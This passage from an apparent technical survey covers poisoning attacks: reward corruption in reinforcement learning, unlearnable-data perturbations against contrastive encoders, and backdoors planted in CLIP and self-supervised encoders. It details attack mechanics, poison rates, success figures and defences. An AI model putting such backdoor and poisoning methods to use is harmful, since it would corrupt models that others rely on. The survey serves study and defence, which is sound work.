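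Here $\rho_R(\pi)$ is the policy's score, its expected discounted return under $R$ multiplied by $1-\gamma$.

Suppose a single state has two actions. The target action truly earns 0.4 and the other earns 0.9. The smallest change that puts the target ahead by 0.1 is to report rewards of 0.7 and 0.6. The learner infers that the true rewards are $0.7-\alpha$ and $0.6+\alpha$ for some unknown $\alpha \ge 0$. Always taking the target action could be arbitrarily bad, and always taking the other guarantees only 0.6. Choosing between them with a fair coin earns 0.65 on average whatever $\alpha$ is, so that is the defence policy. It earns more than the 0.4 the attacker intended, but much less than the 0.9 available from the better action.

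The main theorem guarantees that the defence policy's true score is at least its score under the false rewards, which the learner can calculate. In a test with a four-state chain, the attacker's target policy had a true score of −0.42, the defence policy scored 0.03, and the best policy scored 0.34. Banihashem and colleagues proved that the defence policy beats the target policy, up to terms that depend on the false rewards, under a condition on which states the policies visit. They also proved that without this condition the defence policy can be worse than the target policy by any amount.

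The learner also needs an upper bound on the attacker's margin. If the margin exceeds this bound, the defence policy is the target policy, and the learner has no protection. In the example, a learner that expects a margin of at most 0.1 would accept reports of 0.75 and 0.55 as genuine. A very high bound can also reduce the learner's reward. If rewards of 0.7 and 0.6 are honest, choosing by coin toss needlessly loses 0.05 on average.

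The guarantee can also fail if the attacker changes the rewards more than necessary. Suppose three actions have true rewards of 0.9, 0.3 and 0, and the attacker reports them as 0, 0.3 and 0.4 to make the third look best. The smallest gap in the reported rewards is between the second and third actions, so the learner mixes those two equally. The guarantee says its true average reward is at least 0.35, but it is actually 0.15.

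### Learning live with a limited number of corrupt episodes

Most of the theory makes no assumption about the attacker's aims and limits the amount of corruption instead. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, let an attacker choose the rewards and transitions in $C$ episodes, without telling the learner which episodes or how many. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ steps in total, their learner's regret is at most of order

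$$(C+1)\left(\sqrt{SAT} + SA\,(C+S)\right)$$

leaving out logarithms and powers of the episode length $H$.

Standard methods fail here because they explore early and then stop trying actions that looked bad, so an attacker who corrupts the first few episodes can make them permanently abandon the best action. Lykouris and colleagues instead run about $\log T$ learners in parallel. Learner $\ell$ keeps the data from roughly one episode in $2^\ell$, so once $2^\ell$ exceeds $C$, its data contains at most about one corrupt episode in expectation. These slower but safer learners restrict which actions the faster ones may take.

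Some loss is unavoidable, because in the first $C$ episodes the attacker can give zero reward to every action except the one the agent is least likely to take. The agent then loses reward on the order of $CH$. As training continues, the average loss per episode becomes negligible if $C$ stays fixed, but not if the attacker corrupts a fixed share of episodes.

In the 2019 bound, $C$ multiplies the main term, $\sqrt{T}$. Later work has mostly achieved $\sqrt{T}+C$, where $C$ is added instead. With a million steps and 100 corrupt episodes, and ignoring all other factors, $C\sqrt{T}$ is 100,000 and $\sqrt{T}+C$ is 1,100. For bandits, which are tasks with one step per episode, *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) traces this change to a 2019 result. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) cites a bound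 of order $\sqrt{T}+C$ for MDPs with corrupt transitions.

*Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) gives a bound of order $U+\sqrt{UC}$, where $U$ grows only with the square of $\log T$ but is large if the best actions are barely better than the rest. The bound applies to regret against a fixed policy, when the agent also sees the rewards of actions it did not take. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, study an attacker who sees each action before altering its reward. Many bandit algorithms divide a reward by the probability of the action, so a false reward for an action taken 1% of the time is multiplied by 100. Their algorithm avoids this and has regret of order $\sqrt{dT\log n}+dC$ for $n$ actions with $d$ features. The term $dC$ matches the known lower bound,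 but the learner must know $C$.

### Recorded data and the error that remains

An agent that learns from a log can't try an action again to check a suspicious record. Suppose the log has 10,000 records for each of two actions, every reward is 0 or 1, and the true averages are 0.62 and 0.58. An attacker alters 5% of the records for each action, changing 500 ones to zeros for the first and 500 zeros to ones for the second.

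| | Ones before | Ones after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 6,200 | 5,700 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Second action | 5,800 | 6,300 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

The order of the two averages is now reversed. An uncorrupted log from a task with true averages of 0.57 and 0.63 would look the same, so no statistical method can tell the two cases apart. Even a learner that knows about the 5% corruption should choose the second action, since the first could be worse by as much as 0.16 and better by at most 0.04. Here that choice is wrong and loses 0.04 each time. With 10 million records per action, chance variation would almost disappear, but the attacker would alter 500,000 of them and the order would still be reversed.

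An attacker who may alter a fixed share of the whole log can do more damage by concentrating on rare actions. With 100 pairs of state and action, for example, the rarest pair has at most 1% of the records, so an attacker who may alter 1% of the log can rewrite all of them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used this in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* to prove a lower bound for linear MDPs with $d$ features and $H$ steps per episode. If the attacker may alter a share $\varepsilon$ of the records, every learner has some task on which it loses on the order of $dH\varepsilon$ per episode, even if only rewards change. In ordinary robust estimation, by contrast, the error need not grow with the number of dimensions.

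Their learner replaces the usual regression with one that resists outliers. If the log covers every direction of the feature space, its loss per episode is at most of order

$$\frac{(\sigma+H)\,H^{3/2}\,\mathrm{poly}(d)}{\xi\sqrt{N}} \;+\; \frac{(\sigma+H)\,H^{2}\,\varepsilon}{\xi}$$

where $N$ is the number of records, $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards, and $\xi$, which is at most $1/d$, measures how well the log covers its least-covered direction. The first term goes to zero as $N$ grows. The second doesn't contain $N$ at all, so no amount of data removes it.

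If the log covers only what some good policy would do, the learner can still compete with that policy by lowering its reward estimates for actions with little data. Zhang, Chen and colleagues proved that any method must know the corrupted fraction $\varepsilon$ to decide how much to lower them. Suppose one action makes up 5% of a log and always earns 1, while the other averages 0.5. The first action is best if the log is clean, but it might earn nothing if an attacker altered 5% of the records. Because the log looks the same in both cases, a learner that finds the best action in clean logs must choose the first action in either case, and it loses 0.5 if the records are false. A live agent could check by trying the first action more often.

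These bounds are useless when there are more features than records. Tran, Nika and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, showed that a learner can still succeed if only $s$ of the $d$ features matter. The usual method lowers the estimated value of every state and action separately. The learner doesn't know which features matter, so these reductions have to allow for every possible set of them and become too large. Tran and colleagues' method fixes a policy, makes a cautious estimate only of its total value from the starting state, then improves the policy and repeats. With enough data, the remaining loss is of order $H^3\sqrt{\kappa s\varepsilon}$, where $\kappa$ measures how much more weight some features have under the best policy than in the logged data.

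If only 10 of 10,000 features matter, replacing $d$ by $s$ under the square root makes the bound about 32 times smaller. But the method relies on a regression that is impractical to compute. Using a faster regression raises the remaining loss to order $H^3\sqrt{\kappa s}\,\varepsilon^{1/4}$, and one step of the algorithm still has no known efficient solution.

### How errors add up over an episode

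The swapped actions cost 0.04 per choice. If an episode presents the same choice 100 times, the agent earns 58 instead of 62.

Errors also accumulate in estimates of future reward. The learner of Zhang, Chen and colleagues starts at the last step and works backwards, adding each estimated reward to the estimated value of the steps that follow. If each step adds an error of at most $e$, the estimated value of an $H$-step episode can be wrong by $He$. The learner may underestimate the best policy by $He$ and overestimate a worse one by the same amount, so it can lose up to $2He$ by choosing the worse one. For $e = 0.05$ and 100 steps, the loss can reach 10 out of a possible 100.

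False records of the next state can do more harm than false rewards, because a false reward changes one record by at most 1, while a false next state can change the estimated future return by up to $H$. If 5% of the relevant records lead to a state whose value is wrongly estimated at 100, the error at one step is 5. The bound is then 1,000, which is ten times the largest possible return, so it guarantees nothing.

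### Sharper results for Q-learning

Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, studied an agent whose reward at each step is false with probability $\varepsilon$ and may then take any value, however large. Their algorithm keeps all past rewards for each state and action, limits the influence of extreme values when averaging them, and rejects any average outside a plausible range. The error in the Q-values is of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ plus

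$$\frac{\tilde\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{\lambda_{\min}(1-\gamma)}$$

where $\tilde\sigma$ reflects the size and noise of the true rewards and $\lambda_{\min}$ is how often the agent visits the rarest pair of state and action. They also proved that no method can avoid an error of order $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}/(1-\gamma)$, where $\sigma$ is the noise alone. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ plays the part of episode length, and is 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9.

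The floor depends on noise because noise makes altered records hard to distinguish from honest ones. If every honest record for an action had a reward of exactly 0.62, the median would still be 0.62 after an attacker altered 5% of the records. Maity and Mitra explain that taking medians removes the floor entirely when rewards are noise-free and less than half of the data is corrupted.

The 2025 upper bound depends on $\lambda_{\min}$, but the lower bound does not. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) closes this gap by updating the Q-values once per large batch of data instead of after every step. The remaining error no longer grows for rarely visited state-action pairs, and it matches the lower bound when only the rewards are false. The paper also gives the first guarantee for this kind of Q-learning when both rewards and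 observed next states may be false.

The error from corruption does shrink toward zero with more data when the corruption is confined to some members of a group. *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication* (2026) considers many agents that learn the same task and pool their estimates, where an attacker controls a share $\varepsilon$ of the agents. This error is of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the amount of data per agent. *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (2026) improves this to order $\varepsilon/\sqrt{T}$ for agents that each follow their own path through the task. Honest agents' estimates converge as they gather data, so false estimates are rejected unless they are close to the honest ones. An attacker who could alter 5% of every agent's records would shift the honest estimates too, so these guarantees would not apply.

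| Result | What the attacker corrupts | Error that more data does not remove | Must the learner know the amount? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | A fixed share $\varepsilon$ of live episodes | At least order $H\varepsilon$ per episode | No |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues, full coverage | Share $\varepsilon$ of records | $(\sigma+H)H^2\varepsilon/\xi$ | No |
| Tran and colleagues, partial coverage | Share $\varepsilon$ of recorded episodes | $H^3\sqrt{\kappa s\varepsilon}$ | Yes |
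| Maity and Mitra, 2026 | Share $\varepsilon$ of live rewards | $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}/(1-\gamma)$ | An upper bound |
| *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* | Share $\varepsilon$ of agents | None | – |

### Assumptions that deployed systems are unlikely to meet

A learner doesn't know how much of its data an attacker has altered. It can often use a cautious overestimate, but this weakens the guarantee. In the Q-learning bounds, assuming 5% corruption when the true figure is 0.1% makes the remaining error term about seven times larger.

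Good coverage is even rarer. Logs of driving or medical treatment come mostly from competent people, so they contain few examples of the mistakes an agent must learn to avoid, and an attacker can misrepresent those mistakes by altering very few records. Coverage is also poor when an agent learns live from camera images, because it may never see exactly the same state twice, in which case $\lambda_{\min}$ is practically zero.

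The linear results also assume that the learner is given features in which rewards and transitions are exactly linear. Deployed agents usually learn their features with a neural network, possibly from the same corrupt data. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) extends the theory beyond linear models, but such guarantees still depend on how well the log covers the task. For agents built on neural networks, most of the evidence about robust algorithms comes from benchmark experiments, which a later section covers.

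## Experiments that degrade the features of an encoder

An agent may get its features from an encoder that was trained on altered data. To measure how much this degrades the features, researchers alter a set of images, train an encoder on them from scratch, and use a linear probe to compare its features with those of an encoder trained on clean images.

In most of these experiments, the "attacker" is the owner of the pictures. Because companies have scraped faces from the web without consent, an owner may want to add a faint pattern to each picture before publishing it, so that models trained on the pictures learn little that is useful. Researchers call such data unlearnable. A saboteur could use the same method to ruin somebody else's encoder, and the experiments do not distinguish between these two uses.

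### Why poison made for labelled training fails

The first unlearnable images targeted classifiers trained with labels. If every training picture of a dog carries one faint pattern and every training picture of a cat carries another, a classifier can reach a very low training loss by using only the patterns, which is an example of shortcut learning. New pictures don't have the patterns, so the classifier fails on them.

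He, Zha and Katabi found in *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* (2022) that contrastive learning mostly resists this kind of poison. They poisoned every training picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. One existing method, adversarial poisoning, cut a supervised classifier's accuracy to 8.7%, slightly worse than guessing. An encoder trained on the same pictures with SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, reached 81.5% with a linear probe, compared with 91.8% when trained on clean pictures. With a second method, error-minimising noise, the supervised classifier scored 19.9% and the SimCLR encoder 91.3%.

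Contrastive training does not use labels, and a pattern shared by all dog images does not help the encoder match two crops of the same image when the other candidates include dogs. Data augmentation gives further protection against poisoning. Huang, Styborski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* that self-supervised training teaches an encoder to ignore whatever random crops, flips and colour changes distort, which includes most poison patterns.

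### A shortcut through the contrastive loss

He and colleagues therefore designed a poison that offers contrastive training a shortcut of its own. The attacker trains an encoder $f_\theta$ together with a perturbation $\delta(x)$ for each image $x$, and both lower the contrastive loss:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}}\big(f_\theta;\ x+\delta(x)\big)\right] \quad \text{such that no colour value changes by more than } \tfrac{8}{255}$$

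The attack alternates between a few updates of the encoder and a few updates of the perturbations. Each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, can change by at most 8 levels, or about 3% of the range, and the attack trims any larger change to that limit.

A low loss is a sign of good features only if the encoder has to learn the content of pictures to reach it. This attack lowers the victim's loss by adding a perturbation that the encoder can use to tell which two views belong together. He and colleagues checked this by comparing representations after training. Two views of a poisoned image always had nearly identical representations, while two views of a clean image could have a cosine distance as large as 1, as unrelated images might.

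The poison has to work after augmentation, because SimCLR crops and recolours every picture before the encoder receives it. All the usual augmentations are differentiable (changing the brightness, for example, multiplies each pixel by a number), so the attacker can calculate how a small change to the original picture affects the loss after augmentation, and use this to optimise the perturbation.

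Attacks on two other methods, MoCo and BYOL, need a further adjustment. (BYOL uses no negatives, but researchers usually group it with contrastive methods.) Both methods pass one view through the encoder and the other through a momentum encoder, a copy whose weights slowly follow the original's. Ordinary training sends no gradient through the copy, so an attacker who follows that convention optimises the perturbation for only one of the two branches. When He and colleagues sent the gradient through both branches, the attack reduced the accuracy of a MoCo encoder to 55.1%, compared with 74.8% when they used one branch, and that of a BYOL encoder to 59.6%, compared with 79.9%.

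### How much damage the poison did

The main experiment poisoned all the training images and then trained the probe on clean ones. The attacker knew which algorithm the victim would use.

| CIFAR-10 training images | SimCLR | MoCo | BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.2% |
| Random noise of the same maximum size | 90.4% | 90.1% | 90.7% |
| Poison with a separate pattern for each image | 44.9% | 55.1% | 59.6% |
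| Poison with one pattern for each class | 68.0% | 61.9% | 56.9% |

Random noise did almost no harm, so the damage comes from the design of the perturbations, not their size. Accuracy with even the worst encoder stayed well above the 10% expected from guessing.

The features were also worse for other tasks. With a clean probe on STL-10, another image dataset, the encoder trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 scored 43.1%, compared with 78.2% for one trained on clean CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy fell from 47.2% to 16.7%. Poisoning ImageNet-100, which has larger images, did less damage. Accuracy fell from 69.3% to 48.2% on ImageNet-100 itself and from 82.0% to 67.8% on STL-10.

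Poison loses much of its effect if the victim trains with a different algorithm from the one the attacker expected. Poison made with SimCLR, using a separate pattern for each image, still let MoCo reach 82.0% accuracy and BYOL 85.4%. Poison with one pattern per class transferred far better, and a version made with BYOL kept the accuracy of all three algorithms between 57% and 62%. However, the attacker must know the class of every image to make this kind. That is possible for an owner publishing a labelled collection, but probably not for someone tampering with a large unlabelled scrape.

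The size of the effect also varies between laboratories. When Huang and colleagues reran contrastive poisoning on CIFAR-10, the SimCLR encoder still had an accuracy of 73.1%.

### Bad features or a misled probe

A low probe score does not always mean that the encoder is bad. In *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024) trained the probe, as well as the encoder, on the poisoned pictures, reasoning that someone who steals a dataset may have no other data. With this procedure, adversarial poisoning reduced SimCLR's score to 48.4%, compared with 81.5% in the earlier study.

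The probe learns to classify the representations of poisoned pictures. If the encoder represents clean pictures differently, the probe's boundaries are in the wrong places for them, even if a new probe trained on clean pictures would separate the classes well. Across 16 attacks, Wang, Zhu and Gao found that accuracy fell as the gap between the statistics of clean and poisoned representations grew, with correlations of −0.82 and −0.88 for two measures of the gap. The two studies may differ in other ways, but the change of probe is the most likely reason for the 33-point difference. He and colleagues' procedure therefore gives better evidence of damage to the encoder itself, while the later procedure better represents a thief who has no clean labelled pictures.

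### Poison that works with and without labels

A thief who has labels can try both supervised and contrastive training and keep the better model. Contrastive poison with a separate pattern for each image fails against this strategy. In tests by Wang, Zhu and Gao, a supervised classifier trained on such poison reached 94.5% accuracy, compared with 95.5% on clean data. In the original study, the version with one pattern per class reduced supervised accuracy to about 10%.

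Later attacks targeted both supervised and contrastive learning from the start. The 2023 paper *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks* combined contrastive poisoning with adversarial poisoning. Wang, Zhu and Gao used a simpler method. They noticed that training a supervised classifier on strongly augmented pictures also lowers its contrastive loss, even though the training doesn't optimise that loss. They therefore made ordinary supervised poison, but with the strong augmentations used in contrastive learning. For error-minimising noise, this change lowered SimCLR's accuracy from 89.0% to 52.4%. Making the poison took 2.7 hours on one graphics card, compared with 48 hours for contrastive poisoning. On ImageNet-100, neither supervised training nor any of four self-supervised algorithms exceeded 7.5% accuracy, with the probe again trained on poisoned data.

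Huang and colleagues blurred all the pictures of a class with the same random filter, then applied a second filter that restored them imperfectly. The traces left by this process cover the whole picture, so crops, flips and colour changes do not remove them. On ImageNet-100, accuracy fell from 71.0% to 9.3% for SimCLR and from 75.3% to 11.6% for BYOL.

These filters are not subject to the 8/255 limit, which probably explains part of their strength. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, imposed that limit on the older blurring method that this one is based on. A supervised classifier then scored 87.5%, four points below its accuracy on clean pictures. When Huang and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures blurred without the limit, it scored 21.9%.

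### Defences

He et al. tested several defences on SimCLR encoders. Adversarial training teaches an encoder to give similar representations to pictures that differ only slightly. A poisoned picture differs only slightly from the clean one, so good features for the poisoned picture should also suit the clean one. Matrix completion removes a quarter of the pixels at random and fills them in from the rest, which destroys much of the perturbation.

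| Defence | Separate pattern for each image | One pattern for each class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 68.9% |
| Weak random noise | 54.1% | 90.3% |
| Strong random noise | 73.6% | 73.6% |
| Adversarial training | 79.3% | 82.3% |
| Matrix completion | 85.6% | 88.2% |

Clean training gives 91.8%, so matrix completion recovers most of the loss. But the attacker in these tests had not prepared for matrix completion. Contrastive poisoning already accounts for the augmentations the attacker expects, and a poison optimised to survive missing pixels might work better.

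Supervised training has many more defences, and their results depend heavily on the attack. Huang and colleagues tried converting pictures to greyscale and compressing them heavily as JPEG files. This restored accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 80% for most older poisons, but to only 29.4% for their own poison. It also lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 93.9% to 82.4%. *The Devil's Advocate* (2023) reports that using a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the perturbations before training gives better results than adversarial training.

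### Poisoning only part of the data

Few attackers can alter every picture in a training set. A hospital that publishes its own scans can, but a saboteur who posts pictures on the web controls only a small part of what a scraper collects. Judging the effect of partial poisoning requires comparing it with leaving the poisoned pictures out. He et al. made this comparison for SimCLR, using the poison that adds a separate pattern to each image.

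| Share of CIFAR-10 poisoned | Trained on all pictures | Trained on the clean ones only |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 44.9% | – |
| 90% | 59.1% | 70.6% |
| 80% | 72.2% | 78.6% |
| 50% | 83.7% | 85.2% |
| 20% | 88.1% | 87.9% |
| 5% | 89.6% | 89.5% |

When 20% or less of the pictures were poisoned, the poisoned ones neither helped nor harmed the encoder. Above 20% they did some harm, and at 90% the victim would have gained 11.5 points by removing them, if it could identify them.

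In supervised training the effect usually disappears even faster. When all of CIFAR-10 was poisoned with the filters of Huang and colleagues, a classifier's accuracy was 10.4%. With 80% poisoned, it was 85.7%. Training on only the clean fifth gave 77.4%, so adding the poisoned pictures improved accuracy.

Liu and colleagues offer an explanation. Let $\alpha$ be the poisoned share, $\eta$ the learning rate, and $L_c$ and $L_u$ the average losses on clean and poisoned pictures. For a small training step, the loss on clean pictures changes by about

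$$-\eta\,\nabla L_c\cdot\big[(1-\alpha)\nabla L_c+\alpha\nabla L_u\big] \;=\; -\eta\,(1-\alpha)\,\lVert\nabla L_c\rVert^2$$

The equality holds if the two gradients are perpendicular, which is roughly what they measured. Poisoned pictures then slow learning from the clean ones without reversing it. With 80% of the pictures poisoned, each step makes a fifth of the usual progress. Accuracy in their experiments fell sharply only above that level, when too few clean pictures remained to train a good classifier. With 60% poisoned, accuracy was still 88.6%.

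The gradients may not be perpendicular for every poison. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports that a classifier trained on the clean half of CIFAR-10 scored 91.2%, but only 69.7% when unlearnable pictures were added. The SimCLR results at high poison rates also suggest interference, possibly because the contrastive loss compares pictures with each other, so poisoned pictures serve as negatives for clean ones.

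A person who wants to protect their own pictures may not need to ruin the whole model. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) perturbed only the birds in CIFAR-10, and the classifier's accuracy on birds dropped to nearly zero while its accuracy on the other classes barely fell. This works if all the pictures of a class are poisoned, because the model can learn from any clean ones available elsewhere.

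### Starting from a clean encoder

Many developers download an encoder that somebody else has trained and adapt it with their own labelled pictures. Poison in those pictures does much less harm if the encoder is clean. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, retrained all the layers of an ImageNet-pretrained network on poisoned CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 61.8% with error-minimising noise, compared with 84.1% on clean pictures.

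Freezing the early layers can help more. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested a poison that reduced a network's accuracy to 13.9% when every layer was trained. Accuracy was 79.3% when the first two of the four blocks were pretrained and frozen. They found that these early layers respond mainly to the broad shapes and smooth shading of natural pictures, whereas most of the poison is fine detail, so little of it reaches the layers that are still learning.

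An attacker can prepare for this as well. Li and colleagues optimised perturbations so that a pretrained network would assign each picture to a chosen wrong class. Training on the perturbed pictures reduced accuracy to 14.4%, close to chance.

If the developer freezes the whole encoder and trains only a linear layer on top, the attacker can influence even less of the model. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) added poisoned pictures equal to 3% of the training set. With no limits on how the pictures looked, accuracy fell by 29.5 points, but the pictures were meaningless noise that a simple filter would catch. When the pictures had to resemble real ones, the same method lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. An attacker who wants to do lasting damage to features with inconspicuous pictures mostly has to poison the encoder's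 own training data.

### Encoders trained in other ways

Most tests of unlearnable data on self-supervised encoders have used SimCLR, MoCo, BYOL or their close relatives. There is much less evidence on masked-image training and DINO, which are also widely used. In masked-image training, the encoder sees part of a picture and learns to fill in the rest. A perturbation that identifies two views as a pair offers no obvious shortcut for this task, so the attacker would have to make the hidden parts predictable from the visible ones. DINO trains a student network to match a slowly updated teacher, much as BYOL does, so contrastive poison might also work against it.

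*Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) trained a DINO encoder on a poisoned set of spoken commands and clustered its representations to defend a classifier against the poison. That poison targeted training with labels, so the study does not show how well DINO would resist poison designed to attack it.

### Autoencoders, anomaly detectors and clustering

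Older unsupervised models have similar weaknesses. An anomaly detector learns what normal data looks like and flags anything else. Suppose a detector starts with the average of 1,000 readings, flags any new reading more than 10 units from the average, and updates the average with each reading it accepts. An attacker can repeatedly submit readings exactly 10 units above the current average, which raise the average without being flagged. After about 650 of them, the average has risen by 5, and a reading 15 units above the original average is accepted. By then the attacker has supplied 39% of the data, so this attack also needs a large share of the data.

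Many detectors use an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. The autoencoder reconstructs inputs unlike its training data poorly, so the detector flags any input with a large reconstruction error. If an attacker adds enough malicious traffic to the training data, the autoencoder learns to reconstruct that traffic too, and the detector no longer flags it. Clustering can be more fragile, because in methods that join neighbouring points into groups, a short chain of false points across the gap between two clusters can merge them.

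The 2023 review by Mohus and Li covers much of this older work. The two lines of research now overlap, because some clustering systems train a contrastive encoder first. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) attacks such a system.

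## Experiments that plant backdoors in an encoder

Planting a backdoor in an encoder takes far less poisoned data than lowering its accuracy on all images, which usually requires poisoning a large share of the training data. Most of the attacks described here altered 0.5% of the training images or less.

### How a trigger becomes linked to an object

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label any picture with a small coloured square in it as a dog. The attacker publishes pictures that contain both a dog and the square, and a company's scraper collects them. Contrastive training pulls together the representations of two random crops of each picture, and sometimes one crop shows the dog and the other shows the square. These crops have no content in common, so the encoder can match them only by giving the square a representation like the dog's.

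Later, another developer downloads the encoder, freezes it and trains a linear probe on correctly labelled pictures of dogs, cats and cars. The probe learns which representations belong to dogs. If somebody adds the square to a picture of a car, the encoder gives the picture a dog-like representation and the probe classifies it as a dog. Checking the developer's data would not reveal the problem, because every label is correct and no picture contains the square.

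Random cropping helps protect encoders against poison made for labelled training, but in these experiments it produces the pairs that create the backdoor. Researchers measure the attack success rate, the share of triggered images that the classifier assigns to the attacker's class.

### Image-text models

In models such as OpenAI's CLIP, the positive pair is a picture and its caption. An image encoder and a text encoder learn to give the two similar representations. A user can then classify pictures without labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification, by checking whether a picture's representation is closer to that of "a photo of a dog" or "a photo of a cat". An attacker who writes the captions can use them to link pictures directly to the target class, without relying on cropping.

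Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, trained CLIP models on 3 million captioned pictures from the web. They first tried a targeted attack on a single picture, without a trigger. With three poisoned pairs, or one millionth of the data, the model assigned the picture to a target class chosen at random from 1,000 in 40% of trials. With 15 poisoned pairs in a dataset of 15 million, the attack succeeded 20% of the time.

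The backdoor needed more poison, with 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the data, giving an attack success rate of 50%. This is 100 times the one-in-a-million rate that later papers sometimes mistakenly quote for backdoors. The representations of two unrelated pictures typically had a similarity of about 0.1, which rose to 0.78 when both pictures contained the trigger. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy on ordinary pictures.

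Carlini and Terzis compare these rates with the roughly 1% that earlier backdoor attacks on supervised classifiers needed. However, those attacks left all the labels correct, whereas a false caption works much like a false label. Image-text training does make the attack harder in one way, because the loss on a poisoned pair can fall without the picture's representation moving towards the caption's. The caption's representation can move towards the picture's instead, which doesn't help an attack on the image encoder. Carlini and Terzis therefore used many different captions, since training can move one picture's representation more easily than the representations of many captions.

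Attackers can also target the text encoder. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) poisons captions, and reports a higher success rate when it also poisons images. One defence, CleanCLIP, fine-tunes a suspect model on clean data. But Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *BackdoorIDS* that a later attack, BadCLIP, exposed the limits of this approach.

### Pictures without captions

Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, showed how to attack encoders trained on pictures alone. They pasted a trigger onto half the pictures of one class in ImageNet-100, about 650 pictures, or 0.5% of the dataset. They then trained encoders with six self-supervised methods and fitted linear classifiers using 1% or 10% of the clean labels. Other researchers reran this attack, known as SSL-Backdoor, on four contrastive methods and got success rates from 33.9% to 70.2%.

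PatchSearch, a defence from *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), searches the training data for poisoned images and removes them. It assumes that the trigger is a visible patch, so it is unsuitable for faint patterns that cover the whole image. In *DEFUSE*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026) tested it against the SSL-Backdoor attack with 1% of the data poisoned. PatchSearch found 23.1% of the poisoned images by itself, and 98.3% when it also used 10,000 images known to be clean to help train a classifier.

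*PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) extended the targeted attack to encoders trained without captions. The attacker might, for example, want a particular photograph of a stop sign to be read as a speed limit sign. Each poisoned image combines that photograph with a picture from the target class, so that the two crops taken from it during training sometimes show one each. The attacker doesn't need to alter the photograph at test time. All five defences tested lowered the success rate, but they either made the encoder less useful or required a large clean dataset.

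*Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) explains why SSL-Backdoor often works poorly. SSL-Backdoor puts its trigger on pictures of the target class, so both crops of a picture usually show that class and the encoder can match them without using the trigger. The paper's attack, CorruptEncoder, places the target object and the trigger on an unrelated background so that one crop more often contains the object and the other the trigger. It needs only three pictures of the target class, whereas SSL-Backdoor uses hundreds.

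With 0.5% of the data poisoned, CorruptEncoder had a success rate of 96.2% on ImageNet-100, compared with 76.7% for PoisonedEncoder and 5.5% for SSL-Backdoor. CorruptEncoder's backdoor also carried over to classifiers for other datasets, with success rates of 72.1% for pets and 89% for flowers.

As a defence, Zhang and colleagues proposed taking both crops from nearby parts of the picture. The two crops then tend to show the same thing, either the object or the trigger, so the encoder is less likely to learn to link them. This lowered the attack's success rate, but the encoder also learned less, because contrastive training produces good features largely by matching distant parts of a picture.

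### Noisy Alignment

An attacker who controls the training process can mount a more effective attack than one who only poisons data. BadEncoder, for example, adds a loss term that directly pulls images containing the trigger towards the target class. In *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025) examined why this works so well and designed a data-poisoning attack, Noisy Alignment, to imitate it.

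Let $u$ be the representation of a picture from the target class, scaled to length 1, and $v$ the representation of an unrelated picture with the trigger. The added term in BadEncoder's loss is essentially $1-\cos(v,u)$. Chen and colleagues split $v$ into a part along $u$ and a part at right angles to it:

$$v = \alpha u + v_\perp, \qquad \alpha = v\cdot u, \qquad \cos(v,u) = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2+\lVert v_\perp\rVert^2}}$$

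If the target class is "dog" and the triggered picture shows a panda, $\alpha$ is the representation's component in the dog direction, and $v_\perp$ contains everything else, including most of what identifies the panda. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.6 and the length of $v_\perp$ is 0.8. The cosine between the representation and the dog direction is then 0.6, and a classifier may still recognise the panda. If the length of $v_\perp$ falls to 0.2 while $\alpha$ stays the same, the cosine rises to 0.6/√0.4, or about 0.95.

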